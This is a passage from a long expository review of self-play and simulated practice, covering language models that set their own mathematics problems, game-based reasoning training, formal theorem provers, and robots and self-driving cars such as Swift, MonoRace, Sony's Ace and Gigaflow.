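Pretraining moves a model out of the top rows of the table. Further training moves it towards the bottom row, where it learns almost nothing from problems that were once useful, so someone has to find harder ones. In Go, the opponent gets stronger automatically, and several research groups have tried to get the same effect by having models set their own problems.

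### Models that write their own problems

In 2025, Dong and Ma described the Self-play Theorem Prover (STP), which applies self-play to proofs in Lean. A language model already trained to write Lean proofs writes new statements related to ones it has proved, then tries to prove them. Lean checks every proof, so the model can't earn a reward for a wrong one. Training also rewards the model for writing statements that it can prove only occasionally. STP proved more than a quarter of the statements in LeanWorkbook, a large collection of problems translated into Lean, about twice the previous best of 13%.

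Two other systems from 2025 work outside Lean. In Absolute Zero, the model writes small programming puzzles, such as working out what a given program will print, and running the program in Python gives the right answer. R-Zero uses two models, one that writes mathematics problems and one that solves them. It has no outside checker and treats the solver's most common answer as correct. Both papers reported large gains for models that had only been pretrained.

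Kwan and colleagues tested both, along with their own teacher-and-student system, OpenSIR, on models that had already had further training. They also trained the same models on two sets of more than 7,000 human-written problems each. The table gives the change in average score on seven mathematics tests, in percentage points, and includes only the better of the two human-written sets in each case.

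| Starting model | Human-written problems | Absolute Zero | R-Zero | OpenSIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | +2.7 | +1.1 | +1.6 | +4.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | +1.9 | +0.9 | +0.6 | +3.3 |

With two models that had already learned to reason at length, Absolute Zero and R-Zero lowered scores in three of four cases. Human-written problems added at most 0.9 points, while OpenSIR added 3.7 points for one model and 2.4 for the other.

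Kwan and colleagues think the earlier systems stalled because they kept producing familiar kinds of problem. OpenSIR rewards unfamiliar problems, using a separate network to measure similarity of meaning, and this reward nearly doubled the range of mathematical concepts the problems covered. They also found that the problem writer and the solver had to improve together to keep the difficulty right, as the two players do in Go. But OpenSIR's team ran the competing systems itself, and nobody has shown that the gains continue for nearly as long as AlphaZero's did.

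In another method, Yu and colleagues repeatedly trained two mathematics models on answers the models had produced and selected themselves. By the third round, the smaller model's average score had risen from 37.1 to 40.3 and the larger one's from 45.3 to 50.6. Further rounds brought little improvement or made the models worse, which the team attributes to errors accumulating in the self-made answers. AlphaZero's games don't accumulate errors in this way because the rules determine each game's result.

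Human writing also affects which problems a model invents. Yu and colleagues asked several models for 1,000 questions each and estimated how many distinct kinds of question each produced. Without examples, DeepSeek-V4 produced the equivalent of 12 kinds and GPT-5.5 about 11. Each model had its own tendencies, which apparently came from pretraining. When the team supplied examples from across a set of 175 human-written tasks, the number rose to 29, more than the 20 in the human set.

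### Training on games and testing on mathematics

Some researchers have gone back to games, hoping that a language model will learn to reason by playing them. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used tic-tac-toe, a three-card version of poker and a simple trading game. One model plays both sides and writes out its reasoning before every move.

The two sides often have unequal chances of winning, so SPIRAL compares each result with the average for that game and that side. If the first player in tic-tac-toe averages +0.3, a draw counts as −0.3 for that player and +0.3 for the opponent. Without this correction, the model stopped writing out its reasoning after about 200 training steps.

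After self-play on only the three games, the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small pretrained model, on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning rose from 34.0 to 44.5. Self-play on the poker game alone raised it to 43.4. Training the same model to imitate 25,000 games played by a much larger model raised it to 39.7. Practice against a fixed opponent also did worse than self-play.

It is surprising that playing a three-card game would improve a model's algebra. Liu and colleagues point to habits that carry over, such as working through cases one by one and calculating expected values. But the model may have acquired these techniques in pretraining and learned from the game only to use them more often. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already received further training, gained only 2.0 points, as one would expect if games mostly bring out existing skills.

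Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, used the same three games and the same small model, but tried to reinforce only reasoning that would be useful elsewhere. GPT-4 reads the model's reasoning during a game and gives it two grades. One, φ, measures how general the reasoning is, and the other, ψ, measures whether it deepens and adapts from turn to turn. The training signal becomes

A = (game result − average result) × φ + 0.2 × ψ

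If a player wins through a rule of thumb that makes sense only in poker, the weight φ is close to zero and the win hardly counts. After training, the model's score rose from 10% to 20% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam, and from 3.3% to 13.3% on the 2025 exam. Its score on a programming test rose by about 10 points, to 78%.

AIME has 30 problems a year, so these gains amount to three more solved problems each time. With a true success rate of 20%, chance alone typically moves a score on 30 problems by about 7 points. The two studies also conflict on another contest, AMC 2023, which is a further reason for caution. Liu and colleagues reported that SPIRAL raised the same model's score from 42% to 62%, but when Feng and colleagues ran SPIRAL with its published code, the score fell from 50% to 45%. GPT-4's grades also add an outside opinion about good reasoning, so the score no longer depends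 only on the game's rules.

*GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) aims to increase the number of games. One language model writes a description of a new game, and another turns it into code. The second model can write only certain parts, such as the test for a legal move, while fixed code assigns rewards and conceals hidden cards. A model from a different family then programs the same game from the description alone. If the two versions give different results for the same play, the team rejects the game. This process produced 26 new games. Together with the three from SPIRAL, they yield 336 variants.

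Having so many variants means that the model plays each of them only a few times, so SPIRAL's running averages become unreliable. GameSmith compares a result with

b = (K × ȳ + 4m) / (K + 4)

where ȳ is the average of the *K* other results for the same game and side in the current batch, and *m* is a prediction based on results from the whole collection. Suppose a model plays a game five times, wins one of them, and averages +0.5 in the other four, while the prediction is 0. Then *b* is 0.25, and the win counts as +0.75.

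GameSmith is the most useful of the three for judging self-play because it measured self-play's effect separately. The small model first imitated how a larger model, Qwen3-32B, played these games against itself. The small model then practised against itself.

| Training of Qwen3-4B-Base | Average on 13 reasoning tests |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5 |
| Imitating the larger model on SPIRAL's three games | 60.6 |
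| Imitating the larger model on ordinary reasoning tasks | 60.8 |
| Imitating the larger model on GameSmith's games | 62.5 |
| The same, followed by self-play | 64.9 |

Imitation accounted for 17.0 of the 19.4 points gained, and the model's own self-play added the other 2.4. Most of the gain from imitation was available without games, as the new games added 1.7 points over ordinary reasoning tasks. But imitation requires a stronger teacher, which AlphaZero did not have.

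### Starting without a pretrained model

All these systems began with a model trained on large amounts of human text. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all earlier work on self-play with language models did the same, with the exception of a system for formal mathematics that Poesia and colleagues built in 2024. The paper examines how much a model can learn by self-play when its parameters start out random.

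It uses two networks, a generator and a learner. The generator writes short programs in a very simple language that can in principle express any computation. Each program outputs a sequence of numbers from 0 to 255, and the learner practises predicting the next number. The learner never trains on text, pictures or any other data from the real world.

The difficult part is choosing the generator's reward. The team first tried rewarding sequences that the learner found hard to predict. This fails because a sequence of random numbers is as hard to predict as possible, but the learner can learn nothing from it. They settled on a reward that compares how training on a sequence would change the learner's parameters with how those parameters have moved over the second half of training so far. A sequence the learner has mastered would hardly change the parameters, and a random one would push them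 in an unrelated direction, so the generator gets the highest reward for sequences that extend what the learner has recently been able to learn.

The team then tested the learner on English text, computer code, images, speech, music and DNA. Its predictions improved steadily with more computation, following the curve

L = E + A·C^(−α)

where L is the prediction error, C the computation, and E the level at which the error would eventually settle. The rate of improvement, α, was comparable to that of models trained directly on real data in several domains. Choosing programs at random in the same language worked much less well. The generator found a program for the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and so on) by round 512, whereas random choice would have needed more than 53,000 rounds on average.

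The learner also picked up new rules from examples without further training. It reversed strings of symbols almost perfectly when given enough examples, and it learned to add numbers after about eight.

Self-play can therefore supply some of what pretraining normally supplies. But the study covers only networks with fewer than 25 million parameters, less than a hundredth the size of the small models in the game experiments. The team used real text and DNA to choose training settings, so real data slightly influenced the training. Data from a hand-written grammar prepared models better than self-play did for text and code, though worse for images and sound.

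More fundamentally, Cowsik and colleagues say that no amount of such training can teach a model facts about the world. A model that has never seen English can't know what "triangle" means, so it can't solve an Olympiad problem written in English, however well it predicts sequences. Yoav Levine, who supervised the study, calls it a proof of concept in Science X's *AI learns to predict the world without ever seeing it*. The article also reports that this kind of practice helped a model learn faster from real data afterwards. Self-play may be more useful before pretraining than in place of it.

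### New abilities or better odds

If pretraining matters so much, reinforcement learning may only make a model more reliable at what it could already do. Researchers have argued about this since 2025. In the usual test, a model gets *k* attempts at each problem and solves it if any attempt is right. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the model solves the problem with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

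Suppose a pretrained model has a 5% chance of solving each of 100 problems. After training, it has a 90% chance of solving 60 of them and no chance of solving the other 40.

| | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% solved | Nearly 100% solved |
| After training | 54% solved | 60% solved |

The training made the model much more useful, but it also narrowed the range of problems the model could solve at all. In 2025, Yue and colleagues reported a similar pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Trained models did better when given a few attempts, but untrained models caught up and often overtook them when given many. They concluded that this kind of training makes good answers more frequent without adding new ways of reasoning.

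Researchers at Nvidia disputed this the same year with ProRL. They trained a small model for much longer, over more than 2,000 steps, and on more varied tasks, including logic puzzles. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the original failed however many attempts it had. The gains tended to be larger where the original model had been weak. Both findings can be right, since short training on only familiar mathematics gives a model little chance to learn anything else.

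Counting successes over many attempts can also reward lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guesses at random 256 times has about a 23% chance of hitting the right one. Some of the untrained model's late successes may therefore rest on faulty reasoning. Formal proofs would give a cleaner test, because Lean doesn't accept a right answer without a valid argument.

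The distinction between new and existing abilities is blurry, because a language model gives some tiny probability to nearly every text, including the proof of any theorem that has a short one. Given enough attempts, it can already prove all of those theorems. An untrained Go network also gives some probability to every move of a brilliant game, but nobody describes AlphaZero's training as merely sharpening abilities it already had. If training cuts the attempts needed for a success from 10⁴⁰ to ten, it has in practice added an ability. It is more useful to ask how much training can improve the odds of success, and whether it can keep improving them.

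AlphaProof trained further on variants of a problem it had not yet solved and continued until it found a full solution, which suggests that the improvement can be considerable. The published gains of OpenSIR, SPIRAL and GameSmith are inconclusive because they measure average success on single attempts.

### Mathematics and programming in late 2026

Provers have improved quickly since AlphaProof's silver medal. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists several that work in Lean. Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam competition, a hard contest for North American university students. AxiomProver and the open-source Numina-Lean-Agent solved all 12. Aristotle, from the company Harmonic, reached gold-medal standard on the 2025 IMO problems. It combines a tree search with a component that reasons in ordinary language.

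Systems have also started to solve problems that no person had solved. Aarhus University reports that AlphaProof Nexus, a successor to AlphaProof, worked on 353 open problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős's collection and resolved nine, including two he posed in 1970. It also proved 44 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. The typical cost was a few hundred dollars per problem. If each attempt cost $300, whether or not it succeeded, each solved Erdős problem cost about $12,000, which is still cheap for a result that mathematicians had not found.

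OpenAI set an unreleased version of its Astra model to work on problems whose main result had seen no progress for at least a decade, and published ten solutions. It says each cost less than $2,000 at the prices of an earlier model. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, points out that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. Without that number, the model's success rate can't be calculated or compared with that of AlphaProof Nexus, which solved about 2.5% of the Erdős problems.

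Formal checking makes such results easier to trust, but Lean confirms only that a proof establishes the formal statement. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches what mathematicians meant. For example, subtracting 5 from 3 in Lean gives 0 if both are declared as natural numbers. A translator who forgets this can turn a deep conjecture into a trivial one, and Lean will accept the trivial proof. Such mistakes do little harm in training, but they matter a great deal when somebody announces that an old problem is solved.

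Programming has a larger gap between what the tools check and what people want, as the faulty tests in SWE-Bench Pro showed. Li and colleagues criticize other systems for generating games because they check only that the code runs. Their remedy is to produce two independent versions of each program. This catches most mistakes made by one model, but it can miss a mistake that both make, such as misreading the same vague sentence.

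The leading laboratories do not disclose how much of this progress came from self-play. In the published experiments described here, self-play usually adds 2 to 10 points to the scores of models with three to eight billion parameters, and it adds least to models that were already thoroughly trained. A laboratory may have found a way to make self-play keep improving a model for as long as it improved AlphaZero, but the progress may equally have come from better pretraining, more human-written problems and many more chips.

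## The evidence from robots and vehicles

Mathematics had an exact simulator in its proof checkers all along, but robots and vehicles have only approximate ones. A policy trained in simulation must then work on a real machine whose friction, weight and sensors differ from the simulated ones. Even so, policies trained this way have beaten champion drone pilots and professional table tennis players since 2022. Robots that do household chores have advanced more slowly, and their developers increasingly train them on recordings of people.

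### From the simulator to the machine

Engineers have three main ways to reduce the sim-to-real gap, and they often combine them.

One is to measure the real machine and adjust the simulator to match, which engineers call system identification. Suppose a simulator *f* predicts the next state from the current state *x*, the action *a* and a set of physical values ξ, such as weight and friction. Engineers record the real machine in motion and choose the ξ that minimises

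Σₜ ‖xₜ₊₁ − f(xₜ, aₜ; ξ)‖²

which is the total squared difference between the measured states and the predicted ones.

Another is domain randomization, which means varying the physical values at random during training. The policy then has to maximise its average score over many slightly different worlds:

maximise E_ξ[J(π, ξ)]

where J is the score of policy π in a world with the values ξ. The 300-gram cup from the earlier friction example shows the benefit and the cost. A policy trained with a single friction coefficient pressed with 3 newtons and dropped the more slippery real cups. If the coefficient varies between 0.3 and 0.7 in training, a policy that never drops a cup has to press with about 4.9 newtons. It can now hold the slippery cups, but it might crush one made of paper. A robot that can feel a cup slipping could start gently and tighten its grip, so good sensors reduce this cost.

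The third way is to continue training with data from the real machine. The robot can practise in the real world, which causes delays and breakages. Or engineers can use a small amount of real data to learn a correction *r*, replace f(x, a) with f(x, a) + r(x, a), and continue training in the corrected simulator.

### Swift and MonoRace

Two racing drones used these methods in different combinations. In drone racing, people steer small aircraft through a series of gates while watching video from an onboard camera. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a drone that raced three human champions on an indoor track with seven gates.

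Swift's policy first practised alone in a simulator, which rewarded it for progress towards the next gate and for keeping that gate in view. The team then flew the drone around the real track while a motion-capture system recorded its exact position. They learned from these flights how the real drone's movements differed from the simulated ones and how its estimates of its position went wrong. They corrected the simulator for both and trained the policy further in it.

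Swift won 15 of 25 races, including most of its races against each champion, and its fastest race was half a second quicker than the best human time. It lost four races by hitting its opponent, four by hitting a gate and two by being slower. It could not perceive its opponent, so it took the same risks whether it was ahead or behind.

A team at Delft University of Technology won under harder conditions. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science Robotics*, describes the team's one-camera drone, which competed in Abu Dhabi on a track the organisers had built. The rules banned motion capture and precise measurement of the track. The drone won the time trial for autonomous drones, then beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament. The race took place on 11 and 12 April 2025. Popular Science dates it to November 2025, but DroneXL's *TU Delft's AI-Powered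 Drone Outpaces Human Champions in Historic A2RL Victory* appeared on 18 April 2025.

The published results give no finishing time for any of MonoRace's three human opponents, or for either drone in the final, so MonoRace's victories depended partly on other pilots' failures. It was also the fastest drone in the tournament, finishing its semi-final in 16.59 seconds. The fastest human time in any knockout race was 19.14 seconds.

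MonoRace relied mainly on domain randomization. Its policy trained alone in a simplified simulator in which drag, motor strength and other values varied by up to about 50%, with no further training in the real world. On its fastest lap, the measured forces sometimes differed from the simulator's standard values by more than 30%, but the drone remained stable. The team did use real flights to correct one measurement, the camera's angle, which shifted after crashes because the mount was flexible. They adjusted the measurement until the gates' expected positions in the images more closely matched their actual positions.

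The team trained several networks for the competition, some faster and some safer, which lets us compare the simulator's predictions with real flights.

| Network | Success in simulation | Success in real flights | Average time in simulation | Average real time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M16 | 94% | 1 of 4 | 17.6 s | 16.6 s |
| M17 | 86% | 5 of 7 | 18.0 s | 17.3 s |
| M18 | 86% | 8 of 12 | 20.1 s | 18.8 s |
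| M19 | 100% | 5 of 7 | 20.2 s | 19.6 s |
| M22 | 98% | 7 of 9 | 22.2 s | 22.0 s |
| M23 | 100% | 38 of 43 | 23.8 s | 23.7 s |

The simulator predicted every average time to within about 7%, but predicted crashes much less accurately. Bahnam and colleagues explain that it modelled the drone's motion well but did not accurately model errors in estimating the drone's position from camera images. A simulator can therefore be good enough to teach a skill but poor at predicting how often the skill will fail. There were few real flights, though, and some failures had other causes, such as faulty hardware.

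Neither drone used self-play, and both in effect flew as if they were alone on the track. This weakness showed in a separate race between four autonomous drones, in which MonoRace took an early lead, caught up with slower drones, flew into one of them and finished third.

### Ace, the table tennis robot

Table tennis requires players to respond to an opponent. Sony's research division built Ace, a robot arm that moves on rails beside the table and plays under the sport's official rules. The robot changed considerably over the year that Sony's results cover, so the matches in the April 2026 *Nature* paper should be considered separately from later ones.

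| Matches | Opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025, reported in *Nature* | 5 elite players | Won 3 of 5 matches |
| April 2025, reported in *Nature* | 2 professionals | Lost both matches |
| December 2025 | 2 elite players, 2 professionals | Beat both elite players and one professional |
| February to April 2026 | 8 professionals | Won at least one match against 7 of them |

The first three rows come from Sony AI (2026) and the last from Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026). Elite players here have more than ten years' experience and train for about 20 hours a week (Walia, 2026, *Table tennis robot defeats some of world's best players*). Ace did win a single game against one of the two professionals in April 2025.

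Some of the 2026 matches were internal tests without outside umpires. In the others, Ace faced four professionals and won at least one match against each, including Miyuu Kihara, then 26th in the women's world rankings. It lost most of its matches against one of the men and half against another. Miu Hirano, a two-time Olympic silver medallist who lost to Ace, thought it could rank in the top ten among women but only about 50th among men, whose serves and power might break through its defence. The professionals had also never played Ace before, so they had little chance to find its weaknesses.

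Ace learned to return shots entirely in simulation, then played on the real robot without further training. The simulator also made it possible to give the value function the exact position and spin of the ball during training, while the policy received only the kind of imperfect sensor readings it would get in a match. With the exact data, the value function gave the policy more accurate feedback. The real robot did not need the value function, because the policy alone controls it during a match.

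The simulator was still wrong in places. In Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026), project leader Peter Dürr explains that it overestimated air resistance at high speed, so when the robot began hitting harder smashes, shots that landed on the table in simulation flew too far in reality. The team could discover this only once the robot played well enough to produce such shots. Improving the simulator made the robot play better, which gave the team data for improving the simulator again.

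Between April 2025 and the 2026 matches, Sony updated the models of the ball's flight and of its contact with the table and racket. It also made the policy network about twice as large and the value network about eight times as large, and changed how the robot learned to serve. It fitted stronger motors, removed more than 4 kilograms from the robot's base, and reduced the delay in detecting the ball. All of these changes help the robot, but nobody can tell from the matches how much each contributed.

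### How much of this was self-play

Ace is probably better evidence for simulated practice in general than for self-play. Michael Spranger, president of Sony AI, says that the robot "plays against itself to improve", but the technical descriptions suggest something different. Sony AI's *Outplaying Elite Table Tennis Players* describes simulated practice that starts from shots recorded in human play. After the *Nature* matches, the team added shots from those matches and from tests against professionals. Sony AI explains that Ace must play stronger people to collect experience of how they play, whereas in self-play, harder shots would come from the robot's own improvement.

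| System | Who else was there in training | Tested on a real machine |
|---|---|---|
| Swift | Nobody | Yes |
| MonoRace | Nobody | Yes |
| Ace | Shots based on human play, though Sony's president describes self-play | Yes |

Self-play can still help a robot to cope with unfamiliar opponents. *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares two agents with the same settings, one trained through self-play and the other only against a fixed opponent. The second agent beat that opponent by an average of 14.5 to 0.1, a bigger margin than the self-play agent managed, but it lost to the self-play agent by 14.3 to 0.7. It had learned how to beat one particular opponent, which is a risk for any robot that practises on a fixed collection of human shots.

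Simulated robots have learned physical skills through self-play for much longer. OpenAI's *Competitive Self Play* describes how they learned to tackle, duck and fake in simple contests, such as pushing an opponent out of a sumo ring, without being rewarded for those moves. The experiments took place only in simulation, so they did not test whether the skills would transfer to physical robots.

### Cars that practise with copies of themselves

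Driving is the clearest recent case of self-play outside board and video games. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated traffic in which copies of the policy drove the other cars. The policy learned from a simple reward, without recordings of human driving.

This was possible because their simulator, Gigaflow, produces 42 years of driving experience per hour on a single computer with eight graphics chips. If the cars average 20 kilometres an hour, the training run would take about nine days on that computer. Ten real cars driving without a break at that speed would need more than 900 years to cover the same distance.

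The finished policy scored higher than earlier systems on three driving benchmarks, including tests based on recorded traffic with human drivers. Cusumano-Towner's team reports that in a long simulated test among copies of itself, the policy drove an average of 17.5 years between incidents. That figure measures how well the copies cooperate in Gigaflow, which is easier than driving among people on a wet road.

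Self-play may also have been less important to the benchmark results than it appears. *CaRL* (2025) describes a driving policy trained with the same learning algorithm but without self-play. On one of the three benchmarks, it scored 93.1, compared with 93.8 for Gigaflow's policy, after about a thousandth as much simulated experience. The two used similar total computing power because Gigaflow produces experience much faster. *CaRL* nevertheless describes self-play as promising for real roads because it exposes a policy to more varied traffic.

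Gigaflow's results have also proved hard to reproduce. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an attempt that used different software and made several changes to the training, with the eventual goal of driving in the Estonian city of Tartu. The policies did not reach Gigaflow's performance, and in some situations they drove differently from humans. Because the software and the training both changed, the attempt can't show which of Gigaflow's features were essential.

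Programs trained by self-play can drive differently from people, as theory would suggest, since copies of a program can agree on conventions that no person follows. *SPACeR* (2025) calls this divergence one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads, and proposes an extra reward for driving as a model of human drivers would. This reward resembles the penalty that made the Diplomacy programs compatible with people.

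A small amount of human data may be enough. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compares self-play policies that trained on different numbers of road maps, with and without recordings of human driving. These are the shares of test runs in which the policy caused a collision, with the other cars following a standard formula for keeping their distance:

| Maps used in self-play | Human driving data | Collisions caused |
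|---|---|---|
| 10 | None | 42.8% |
| 10 | 30 minutes | 33.1% |
| 10 | 3 hours | 37.3% |
| 100 | None | 28.9% |
| 100 | 30 minutes | 16.8% |
| 100 | 3 hours | 21.8% |
| 1,000 | None | 5.8% |
| 10,000 | None | 3.2% |
| 50,000 | None | 3.8% |

With 100 maps, adding 30 minutes of human driving data to the training reduced collisions by about two-fifths. Adding three hours helped less, which is surprising and may reflect how the training used the data. A policy trained on 1,000 maps without human data had about a third as many collisions as one trained on 100 maps with the best human data. The variety of simulated roads therefore mattered most for avoiding collisions, although a car can avoid collisions and still drive in ways that confuse people.

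Companies have begun to use self-play in vehicles. PlusAI (2026), which develops self-driving trucks, says that self-play lets its system rehearse difficult encounters with other drivers millions of times. The learned policy generates several possible paths, and a separate safety system rejects any that fail checks for collisions and other basic constraints. This is the company's description of its own product, and it includes no comparison with a truck trained without self-play.

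### What the successes share

All these systems have a clear score. A drone passes through a gate or misses it, a table tennis player wins or loses the point, and a car reaches its destination or hits something. Mistakes also have consequences within seconds. MonoRace sends about 8,300 sets of commands to its motors during a 16.6-second run, which would make credit assignment difficult if the only reward came at the finish. But a bad turn usually makes the drone miss a gate almost at once.

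The physics is also easier to simulate than it looks. Collisions are hard to simulate, but a racing drone or a car is supposed to avoid them, so the simulator can end the run at the first contact without working out what would happen next. Ace has to hit the ball, but the contact is brief, and the same ball meets the same table and racket thousands of times, so engineers can measure it carefully.

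A few numbers are enough to describe a racing drone's situation. MonoRace's policy takes in 20 numbers and has only about 10,000 parameters. A crumpled shirt can't be described so compactly, because each part of the cloth can bend separately and the folds hide much of it from the camera.

Household chores lack several of these advantages. A robot that loads a dishwasher handles objects for most of the task, and every kitchen has different plates. A robot folding laundry has to pull, smooth and release cloth whose stiffness varies between garments. Domain randomization can vary the friction of a simulated shirt, but it works only if the simulator can also represent how cloth bunches between two fingers.

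Success rates for such work are hard to find and harder to compare. In August 2026, the robotics company Skild AI announced S1, a model meant to learn tasks of up to ten minutes from one video. Its headline result is 66%. DataNorth's *Skild AI launches S1* notes that this figure comes from an unpublished internal benchmark, with no number of trials, margin of error or comparison with another company's model. If the figure means that two in three tasks succeed, and the results are independent, a robot given three chores would finish all of them about 29% of the time. Generalist AI had announced a competing model the day before, which learns from a demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds. Neither announcement shows how well a robot would do in a home its makers had never visited.

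Eric Jang expects the first few general-purpose home robots to go on sale in October 2027. He thinks they will interest a few thousand enthusiasts and might pick things up around the house or fold laundry, but will not be useful enough to replace a person.

### Learning from people instead

Robot developers have mostly responded to these difficulties by collecting human data. For years, the main method was teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot remotely while a computer records the camera images and the robot's movements. The robot then learns to imitate the recordings. Teleoperation does not require a simulator or a numerical reward, because the person chooses the actions and judges whether they work.

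Teleoperation produces data slowly because each hour of recording takes a person an hour of operating a robot. Skild AI's *Learning by watching human videos* (2026) adds that most of this data comes from laboratories or the few places that already have robots, so it leaves out much of the variety of ordinary life. People doing things with their own hands are far more common, and recording them requires no robot.

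Jang (2026), in *Smooth Exponentials for Robotics*, says that this changed his mind. He used to think that home robots would need millions of hours of teleoperation in customers' homes. He now thinks that a model can learn general abilities from other kinds of data, then learn to control a particular robot from a small amount of data about that robot. He gives rough orders of magnitude for what companies used in 2026:

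| Kind of data | Rough amount |
|---|---|
| First-person video of people | Millions of hours |
| Recordings from grippers that people hold in their hands | Hundreds of thousands of hours |
| Teleoperated robots, possibly of several designs | Tens of thousands of hours |
| Good demonstrations on the exact robot, for a polished performance | A few hours |

The table resembles the training of a language model, in which a vast amount of general material comes first and a little specialised material comes last. The two kinds of human recording in the top rows don't depend on a particular robot, so a company can reuse them when it changes the robot's design. Jang adds that some ordinary language models, including GPT-6 Astra, have started to do robotic tasks quite competently without special training for robots. That would be further evidence that useful knowledge can come from outside robotics.

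The handheld grippers and the robot data have to supply some of what video leaves out, such as the force of a grip. The roboticist Rodney Brooks doubts this will be enough. According to *The Physical AI Gamble*, he calls learning complex movements from videos alone "pure fantasy" and expects robots to remain far less dexterous than people for at least another decade. He points to the thousands of touch receptors in a human hand, which today's robots can't match.

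Jang and Brooks disagree less than their predictions suggest. Jang's recipe includes data from real robots, and he expects the first products to do chores that need little delicate touch. They disagree mainly about how quickly the remaining skills will follow. A fair test would be a task in which touch matters more than sight, such as finding a key in a full pocket.

### The size of the data gap

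Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated in *Science Robotics* in August 2025 that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model. He argued that robots have nothing close to this amount of data, and doubted that simulation, video or teleoperation would close the gap quickly. Simulation works well for running and acrobatics but has done poorly at dexterous work. Video doesn't directly give the three-dimensional movements a robot needs, and teleoperation is slow.

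He proposed using conventional engineering to build robots that are useful now, such as machines that sort parcels, and letting them collect data while they earn money. Self-driving cars already do something similar. On this view, the data comes last, because nobody will pay for thousands of robots until they work fairly well.

Goldberg's total of a hundred thousand years is about 880 million hours. If Jang's figures are right, companies have between one and nine million hours of first-person video, roughly 0.1% to 1% of that total, and between 10,000 and 90,000 hours of teleoperation, at most about 0.01%. The gap was still very large in 2026, even if video counts in full.

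However, an hour of video contains far more raw information than an hour of reading, though much of it is repetitive, and a model may learn only a few new things from an hour of someone washing dishes. Robots may also need less data than language models did, since a machine that loads dishwashers doesn't have to know about tax law. If a model can get general knowledge from text and video, the comparison should count only the extra data it needs to learn movement, which nobody has measured well. Goldberg's number measures how much the two fields' data supplies differ, but it is not an estimate of how much data robots would need.

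If the first capable home robots come from training on human data, the missing input will have been data, as it largely was in mathematics, rather than a simulator or self-play. Simulated practice might still come afterwards, to make robots that learned by imitation faster and more reliable. The same videos could also train a world model for that practice, in which case a lack of data would also explain the lack of a simulator.

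### What the contrast means for the explanations

The contrast between racing and housework supports the simulator explanation more than the others. Most chores are easy to score, so the lack of an agreed standard can't explain why they are hard for robots. They differ most clearly from drone racing in that they involve contact with varied, soft or slippery objects. Ace also improved as its simulated physics did, but too much else changed at the same time to isolate the effect of the physics.

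A reliable score matters more on the road. A simple reward was enough to teach cars to avoid one another in simulation, which weakens Domingos's argument that a driving goal is too hard to specify. But researchers added human data because avoiding collisions is only part of good driving. A reward that counts only crashes does not penalize a car for waiting so long at a junction that the driver behind loses patience.

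The algorithms were mostly old. MonoRace trained with PPO, the 2017 method that also did well in games with hidden information, and Swift used a method of the same broad kind. A team in 2018 could have run this type of training, but without the fast simulators, the measured corrections or the experience of which quantities to vary. Algorithmic techniques such as Ace's better-informed value function did help, but these results don't depend on a new theory of learning.

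Computing power helped most where a fast simulator already existed. Gigaflow could simulate thousands of years of driving on eight graphics chips because its simulator was designed to run efficiently on them. The same chips would do little for a robot that learns by handling real plates. MonoRace's finished policy was tiny, so its success did not depend on running a large model on the drone.

### Hands, sensors and motors

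None of the four explanations covers the physical limits of the robot. A robot may choose the right movement but lack the strength, speed or precision to carry it out, whereas a chess program can always make the move it chooses.

Ace depended heavily on its hardware. Sony built the arm for table tennis and gave it nine ordinary high-speed cameras and three systems that measure the ball's spin. Ace reacts in about 20 milliseconds, compared with about 230 for an elite human player. Dürr says that earlier table tennis robots often relied on standard arms and less specialised perception. Some of Ace's advantage over people and those earlier robots therefore comes from engineering that no learning method could replace. Swift also reacted faster than people, in about 40 milliseconds compared with 220.

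MonoRace had the opposite problem. Its drone had two faults that a perfect simulator of the intended drone would not have included. Hard turns and vibration pushed the motion sensor past its limit of 16 times the acceleration of gravity, and the false readings caused several crashes. The team programmed the drone to rely on a model of its own motion whenever this happened. Loose camera cables corrupted between 8% and 75% of the images on ten recorded flights.

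Better simulation can't make up for a missing sense either. If a robot's fingers can't detect slipping, a policy trained in an exact simulation of the robot can't feel slipping either. The policy may learn to compensate by relying on vision or gripping harder, but for some objects neither will work.

Teleoperation helps show whether a robot is limited by its hardware or by its control policy. If a skilled person can fold a shirt by controlling a robot through its own cameras, its hands and sensors are good enough for that task, and the remaining problem is choosing the movements. If the person fails too, more training is unlikely to help. Companies have recorded tens of thousands of hours of teleoperation, so existing robots can evidently do many tasks that they can't yet do reliably alone. But people tend to record tasks their robots can manage, so the recordings are a poor guide to whether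 the hardware is good enough for other manual tasks.
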